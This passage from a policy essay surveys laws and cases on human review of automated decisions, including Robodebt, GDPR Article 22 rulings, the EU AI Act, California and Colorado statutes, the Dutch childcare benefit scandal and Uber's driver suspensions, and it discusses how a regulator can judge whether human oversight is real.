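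But benefits depended on what people had earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly and assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. It would then calculate a debt for benefits she had been entitled to.

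Before Robodebt, staff often checked such discrepancies with employers. The scheme moved this work to recipients, some of whom needed payslips from several years earlier and from employers that had closed. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the burden of proof should fall on the organisation that uses an AI system. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but the argument applies just as well.

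Some people appealed and won. In 2017 a member of the administrative appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal these rulings, but it kept averaging income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients couldn't easily find out that the argument had worked.

The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019 and announced refunds the following year. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

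Robodebt shows that many decisions can be wrong even when few people appeal. A debt that rested only on averaging had no legal basis, whether or not the person appealed. For these debts, *q* in the formula for health insurance denials would have been close to 100%.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays 370 rand a month, about $23. An automated system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income or employment. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that regulations from April 2022 required people to apply through an online form and in many cases treated the automated result as final.

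Both checks could go wrong. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The databases were out of date and could list unemployed people as employed. Applicants could appeal only online, so people without a phone or internet access faced the same barrier again.

Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. He attributes the fall to the new application process. The figures don't show how many people the system wrongly refused, since changes in the rules or people's incomes could also have reduced the number of recipients.

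In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, went to court together with the campaign group #PayTheGrants. Their case meant that applicants did not have to bring their own, and it let the two groups challenge the rules rather than individual refusals. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks.

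The government appealed, and Gaffley writes that the Supreme Court of Appeal is due to hear the case. In South Africa, an appeal ordinarily suspends the order it challenges, so the High Court's ruling may not change how the agency treats applicants until the appeal is decided.

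## What does the law require of the human in the decision?

South Africa's grant regulations often treated the result of an automated check as final. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to guarantee human involvement. Some rules require a person to take part before a decision takes effect, while others only let the affected person request a human review afterwards. American credit law requires creditors to give reasons but doesn't require a person to be involved.

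### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or stopping a benefit would normally qualify, but choosing which advertisement to show usually would not.

An organisation may still automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

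An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR doesn't define human intervention, but European data protection authorities did so in joint guidelines adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. Routinely applying the computer's result without any real influence on it doesn't count as human intervention.

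Articles 13 to 15 also require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and what the likely consequences are, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must do this when it collects their data and again if they ask.

A separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts. It bans solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The *Loomis* ruling serves a similar purpose for sentencing in Wisconsin.

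### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

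The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object.

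The judges wanted to prevent applicants from being left without an explanation of the agency's automated scoring. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe them one, and the bank usually couldn't provide one because it doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

The ruling means that an organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having someone at another organisation sign the refusal. But the Court gave no percentage or other test for how much reliance counts as "strong". A bank that refuses nearly everybody with a low score relies strongly on it, but a bank that uses the score to choose which applications to read closely is harder to classify.

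### What an intelligible explanation contains

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the credit agency had used her data.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

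Under this ruling, a European lender could not send the refused borrower in the previous section only its scoring formula. It could explain that it had recorded a debt of $12,000 and would have approved her application if the debt had been $8,000. If $5,000 of the recorded debt belonged to someone else, she could then see that the figure was wrong and would have reason to think that correcting it would change the decision.

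Under the ruling, an agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### The AI Act's duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act bases its duties on the type of system rather than on whether a person took part in the decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, public benefits, credit scoring, policing and courts. A tool that only performs a narrow or preparatory task can fall outside this category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, unless it profiles individuals.

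The EU AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging. The GDPR has no such limit, because even simple arithmetic on personal data can be automated processing.

Under Article 14, the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to

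- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people if it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it starts using one at work.

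These articles require that somebody be able to reject an output, but they don't generally require a person to examine every case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities where two checks would be disproportionate.

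Article 86 gives the affected person a right to have the deployer explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the system's output, but it can have been made by a human. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides such a right.

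Most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Negotiators agreed on the amending law on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

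Platform workers have a stronger rule. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It isn't enough that a person could have stepped in. The worker can also demand written reasons and a review. Member states must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus would do to Article 22

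In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a second bill, usually called the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR itself. Article 22 currently states a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission's version would instead list three conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. These conditions would match today's exceptions, and the right to human intervention would remain.

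That reordering would change little by itself, since the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The proposal's added wording matters more, because automation could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An applicant can currently argue that a lender doesn't need to automate a refusal because a loan officer could decide, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

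EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EDRi opposes the change, and this is a prediction, but the wording does remove one reason for a company to involve a person in the original decision. The affected person would then have to ask for human review afterwards, and judging by the figures on health insurance appeals, few people probably would.

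The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have rejected the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council then agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Detailed summaries in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, cover changes to data requests, breach notices and sensitive data used in AI, but mention no change to Article 22. This fits the earlier report, though an omission from a summary is weaker evidence than the legal text.

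Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026, which largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from the civil liberties committee's earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part of the bill, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Lewis Silkin still described Parliament's position as pending on 10 November. Negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament agrees one, and EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027. The current Article 22 applies until a final text takes effect.

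### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain had the same Article 22 until February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. In most circumstances, organisations may now make solely automated decisions with significant effects if they provide safeguards. Restrictions close to the old ones remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The safeguards must include information about the decision, a chance for the affected person to make representations, human intervention if she wants it, and a way to contest the result. These are similar to the EU's safeguards. The main difference is that a British company no longer has to fit an ordinary automated decision into one of three exceptions.

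Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether a person's involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review or list the documents that the person must read, but ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

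For DWP's fraud model, the test concerns what the employee does with a referred request. If she examines the claimant's evidence and is free to approve the payment, she is probably meaningfully involved. The requests that DWP approves automatically are harder to describe as human decisions. Granting a benefit also has a legal effect, and the definition doesn't depend on whether the claimant welcomes the result.

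The data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) explains that under the draft, employers would have to assess closely how much a person is involved and be cautious about tools that make the final decision rather than only analyse candidates' data. A link to a software supplier's privacy policy would probably not be enough to inform applicants. The regulator also expects regular tests and monthly reviews for bias. The draft can change, and even final guidance would interpret the Act without adding duties to it.

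### Reasons without a person

American credit law doesn't require human judgement. A lender may let software refuse every application, provided the lender follows the rules on discrimination and notice. It generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

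Some lenders score applications first and have an employee examine the borderline ones. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons given for a refusal to come from the part of the process that led to it. If an applicant's score was borderline and an employee then refused her, the lender must draw reasons from both the score and the employee's assessment, even though the employee made the final decision.

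Another federal law applies when the refusal is based on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors with the agency, which must investigate. But she has no general right to have a person at the bank reconsider her application.

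### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulator has the most detailed American definition of human involvement. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They apply to larger private businesses. Those already using such technology must comply from 1 January 2027.

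A person counts as involved only if she meets all of these conditions:

1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer meets these conditions, the technology doesn't replace human judgement and these rules don't apply. If she doesn't, the business must tell people before it uses the technology on them, explain on request how it reached the result, and usually let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. There are also exceptions for some tools used in hiring, admissions and allocating work.

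A newer statute, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system's output for these decisions. An employer that relies *primarily* on the output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. An employer that relies on it less than that has no duty to corroborate.

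The reviewer may use personnel files, the employee's work, a manager's evaluation, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, but she may also use the data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse scanner fails to record an hour of work, and the system rates the employee as slow. A reviewer who checks the rating against the scanner log will find the same hour missing and may think the rating is confirmed. She could discover the fault by talking to the employee or counting the parcels, but the law leaves the choice of evidence to her and the employer.

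If the human reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer can still dismiss the employee on other grounds.

An employer that relies primarily on the system to discipline or terminate an employee must give the employee a separate notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied on the system, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the system used. An earlier version of the bill would have provided a copy of the last 12 months of that data, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). A description is easier to read, but an employee who suspects a faulty scanner would learn more from the data itself.

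National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". This gives employers an incentive to claim that a score was only one consideration. The law partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employees can't bring such a case themselves because lawmakers removed that right from the bill. Enforcement is left to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

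The law is also narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The EU directive would protect a driver who works for a platform as a contractor, but SB 947 would not.

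### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a lower threshold. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, even if a person made the decision. People who were refused would have received reasons and a chance to appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

That version never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it in May with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences a decision. After an adverse result, the affected person can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review, but the organisation has to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

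### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must do | What the affected person may demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | Intervene when asked, with power to change the result | Information about the logic; human intervention; a chance to give her view and contest | May 2018 |
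| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Use of a high-risk system; for an explanation, a significant decision based on its output | Oversee the system and be able to reject its outputs or stop it | Notice; explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account | Take the decision | Written reasons and a review | December 2026 |
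| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when asked | Information; a chance to make representations and contest; human intervention | February 2026 |
| US credit law | Refusal of credit | Nothing | Specific principal reasons; correction of errors in a credit report | 1970s |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Hear an appeal, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | Notice; explanation; usually an opt-out or appeal | January 2027 |
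| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on an automated output | Corroborate the decision before the employer acts on the output | Notice; description of the data about them | July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences an important decision | Review an adverse decision when asked, as far as commercially reasonable | Explanation; correction of data; human review | January 2027 |

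### A person who decides and a person who signs

Any law that treats human and automated decisions differently needs a way to recognise when a person only signs off on an automated decision. Wagner, a researcher quoted in *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), calls this "quasi-automation". In a 2018 letter cited in the essay, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without supervisors' input. Amazon responded that supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true if supervisors had the power to override but never used it.

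Lawmakers have tried two ways to judge whether a person is involved enough in a decision. One is to look at her role, including what she knows, what she reads and what she may change. California's privacy rules and the European guidelines both take this approach. An employee who sees only a score and a "confirm" button fails the California test because she hasn't analysed the other relevant information. An employee who reads the file and is free to approve the application passes, even if she usually agrees with the score.

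The other way is to look at how much the output influences the result, as the Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA* and as SB 947 does with the phrase "primarily relies". New York City's hiring law also depends partly on how much weight an employer gives a tool.

The two approaches can lead to different answers. Suppose a loan officer is well trained, reads every file and has full authority, but refuses almost everyone with a low score because she considers the score the best evidence available. Under California's privacy definition, she is involved in the decision. But under *SCHUFA*, the credit agency may still have made an automated decision, because her bank draws strongly on its score.

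How often the officer agrees with the score doesn't show how much it influences her, since she might have refused most of the same applicants without it. A bank could measure the influence by hiding the score in a random sample of applications, as the Wisconsin trial did with the PSA, but none of these laws requires it to. A court will more often have to infer the influence from the bank's instructions, the officer's notes and the cases where she disagreed with the score.

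A person's involvement also affects what the applicant can demand. If a bank officer really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, so the applicant can't use it to demand that a second person intervene. California's privacy regulations also stop applying once a person is sufficiently involved. The applicant may get a better first decision but fewer rights to challenge it. The AI Act's right to an explanation and the notice required by SB 947 avoid this trade-off because they also apply when a person decides with the help of a system's output.

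## Do these rules secure real human judgement?

A law can specify what a reviewer must know, read and be free to change, but it can't make her good at recognising a wrong output, and it rarely covers the targets and deadlines her manager sets. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that most people can't do what these rules require of them, and that the rules do harm by making faulty tools look safe.

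### Green's case against relying on a person

Green, who had run experiments with Chen on how people use risk scores, collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk tools used in American criminal courts and in Allegheny County's child protection office. He found three approaches to oversight in them.

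| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The GDPR's Article 22 |
| Stress that people keep their discretion | 14 | The *Loomis* ruling on COMPAS |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on face recognition |

Green considers restrictions on solely automated decisions the easiest to avoid, because an organisation can add a person who approves everything. They also do not cover many of the most controversial decisions, because a judge or caseworker already has the final say. The *SCHUFA* ruling has since made the European rule harder to avoid.

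Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. Green cites American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants, and London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system. The officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

The documents that call for "meaningful" involvement generally say that the reviewer should be free to disagree, understand the tool, and weigh all the relevant information. Green answers that judges are already free to disagree, and that explanations often lead people to accept wrong advice. Weighing all the information is difficult because a risk score draws attention to risk. In experiments, people who saw a score gave risk more weight than other considerations, often without noticing.

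Requiring human review gives false comfort if reviewers can't catch the tool's mistakes. Green's example is *Loomis*, in which the court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS but let judges use it because they kept their discretion. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, so one that never changes a sentence is useless. He argues that officials should improve a tool or stop using it if they don't trust it without frequent overrides.

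Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong. The judge in Wisconsin did better than automatically following the PSA would have, at least if unnecessary cash bail is considered the much worse mistake, and Allegheny's call workers caught many faulty scores. Green also treats judges' stricter overrides as harmful, although a judge may have aims other than predicting misconduct. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that an agency shouldn't assume its staff can catch a tool's errors until it has tested whether they can.

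The claim about false comfort rests mainly on what courts and agencies have said in defence of their tools. Nobody seems to have measured whether agencies adopt worse tools when a law requires a human reviewer. But merely involving an official raised fairness ratings in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, so an agency could gain approval by adding an official who catches no errors.

### Who takes the blame

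*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest the machine can be blamed when such a system fails, though she had little power to prevent the failure. The blame she absorbs protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. News reports concentrated on human error. The operators did make a serious mistake, but they were acting on wrong information. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. The plant's managers had also known about the clogged filters that set off the accident.

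Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

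Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers should have checked the match properly, but the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief himself said it was wrong 96% of the time.

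People without real control may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than those who had a choice. If an organisation gives its reviewers no real options, they may see little reason to check decisions closely, even though they may be blamed when something goes wrong.

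### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | An override that has no effect, or only seconds in which to use it |
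| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and her options | Missing reasons, time pressure, or seeing the score before the file |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Exhaustion, or work too dull to hold her attention |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Poor motivation, or another duty that conflicts with the review |

Some measures can help with one condition and hurt another. If a reviewer has to explain her decisions, she may study each case more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the tool, she may accept an output she doubts.

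Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. That person's oversight is effective if they also have fitting intentions. On this account, the operators in Elish's cases took more blame than they deserved because they lacked some of the power or knowledge that responsibility requires.

The four conditions help explain why a review failed but are harder to apply in advance. By this definition, a reviewer has enough knowledge if she knows enough to reduce the risk, and nobody can be sure of that without testing her. A regulator can check directly that an override button works, but has to look at results to learn whether the reviewer knows when to use it. Sterz and colleagues left the terms vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight.

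Fink reads the EU AI Act similarly. In a chapter summarised by Leiden University (2026), she groups the Act's oversight requirements under the reviewer's authority, comprehension and working environment, which includes targets and workload. Intentions are not a separate category, although they matter a great deal in practice.

### The Dutch childcare benefit checks

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to find childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. It operated from April 2013 to July 2020 and gave people on low incomes higher risk scores, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Whether an applicant had Dutch nationality was also a risk factor in the model.

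A civil servant had to review the high-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the reviewers couldn't see what information had produced a score. They therefore couldn't tell whether an application had scored high because of a suspicious invoice or because the parent was Moroccan. Asking the parents helped little, because the authority often refused to tell them what it thought was wrong or missing.

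The reviewers had plenty of causal power, since they could label a parent a fraudster over a small error. Later steps left less room for judgement. If a parent with this label had to repay more than €3,000, the authority recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Managers also had reason to want fraud findings, because the authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection.

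Staff further along the process sometimes misunderstood the labels, so each office could believe that another had made the real judgement. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) describes a checkbox called "1x1", which meant that a case needed further assessment. Caseworkers at the debt collection centre had been told otherwise and thought it marked proven fraud, so they refused a personal payment plan to parents whose cases were marked this way.

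Enbergs and colleagues also found a feedback loop. The authority kept a list of people it suspected, and its models sent any new warning about them to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. Until 2019, the authority also used the list to train and test the models.

Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 50 in each group contain errors. Caseworkers check 400 from the first group and find 20 errors, and check 100 from the second and find 5. If a developer treats every unchecked application as correct, the first group looks four times as risky, and the next model will send even more of that group's applications for checking. Such a loop can mislead even if caseworkers judge every file correctly, so better reviewers wouldn't have solved the problem.

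Amnesty International is a campaigning organisation, but it drew on investigations by the Dutch data protection authority and parliament. Its account doesn't show how much of the harm came from the model, because the repayment rules were harsh for any parent who made a mistake. Compensation figures are also a poor guide to the number of victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that at least 20,000 people who received €30,000 or more were not victims.

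### Rehabilitation stays and nH Predict

Some American patients go from hospital to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. An algorithm called nH Predict estimates how long they will need to stay by comparing each patient with records of millions of others. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used it through its subsidiary naviHealth.

In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the program predicted. The report was based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide for planning care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

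If the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, it left her little room. Suppose she has 20 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 400 days in total. A 1% margin is four days across all of them. If one patient needs a week longer than predicted, she will miss her target unless others leave earlier than predicted.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is almost the reverse of the Dutch case. The case managers knew their patients and could learn things that the program didn't have data on, such as that a patient still couldn't climb the stairs to her flat. The target discouraged them from using that knowledge. It directly affected their intentions, and also their causal power if they couldn't get an exception approved.

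The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month. Their complaint alleges that the company disciplined staff who departed from the predictions, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the 90% figure, even if correct, covers very few of the denials.

In February 2025 the federal court dismissed several claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue two claims based on their insurance contracts. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. The insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions. The families therefore didn't need a law on automated decisions, because they could rely on the insurer's own promise that people would decide.

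### Uber's drivers

Drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found instead that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. In related rulings the same day, the court ordered Uber and another ride company, Ola, to tell drivers more about their automated decisions.

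A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that a French human rights group complained about Uber in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million. The decision covers events between 2018 and 2022.

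The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or who had low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. In the appeal court case, by contrast, there were human reviewers, but the court found that they did too little for their review to count.

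Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and other kinds of decision, including temporary suspensions. A later human review wouldn't have replaced the income a suspended driver lost while waiting for it.

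The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and that no court has made a final ruling. The fine shows that regulators can enforce the rule, but drivers waited six years from the first complaint, and the outcome could still change.

### What an agreement rate can tell a regulator

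Uber's case depended partly on whether a person took part at all. It is harder to tell whether a reviewer is exercising real judgement when they look at each case but nearly always agree with the tool. Green notes that guidance from European data protection authorities in 2018 and Britain's ICO in 2020 treats very frequent agreement as a warning sign that decisions are really automated.

Suppose that a reviewer agrees with 95% of a tool's outputs. She may be approving them without thought, or the tool may be right 95% of the time. In terms of the tool's error rate *e*, her hit rate *H* and her false-alarm rate *F*,

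$$\text{agreement rate}=1-\big[eH+(1-e)F\big]$$

A regulator who knows only the agreement rate has one equation with three unknowns. In each row below, the reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, each with two possible answers, and overturns 50.

| Tool and reviewer | Wrong outputs before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right 95% of the time; reviewer overturns only wrong outputs | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
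| Tool is right 95% of the time; reviewer overturns outputs at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Tool is right 60% of the time; reviewer overturns only wrong outputs | 400 | 50 | 0 | 350 |

The agreement rate is the same in each case, even though the reviewer may remove all the errors, nearly double them or leave most of them in place. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be a bad rule for the same reason, since staff could meet it by overturning cases at random. Agreement is stronger evidence when the regulator knows how often the tool is wrong. If independent checks show that 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer has accepted all 1,000 she reviewed, she has missed about 50 mistakes.

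The time spent on each case can also show that a review is nominal. In 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time. Cigna said that the process applied to routine claims after treatment and didn't deny anybody care. A longer time doesn't prove that a review was real, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file and still copy the tool's answer.

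A more informative check is whether reviewers used facts the tool didn't have. An agency's records may show whether reviewers opened a medical report, phoned the claimant or looked up an address in another database. These records show that reviewers had the information, but not whether it influenced them.

Planting cases with known errors tests a reviewer's judgement directly. If she approves all of 20 planted errors, she probably catches fewer than 14% of such errors, and the agency can hardly call her a safeguard. The agency also has to plant correct cases to find out whether she overturns correct outputs. An investigator could combine this test with the working records and the staff's targets, which would have been revealing in both the Dutch and the UnitedHealth cases.

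### Reasons to keep a person who doesn't improve accuracy

Green judges oversight mainly by whether people catch a tool's errors and biases. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, reply that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. They list nine roles, including taking over when a system breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and being accountable for the result.

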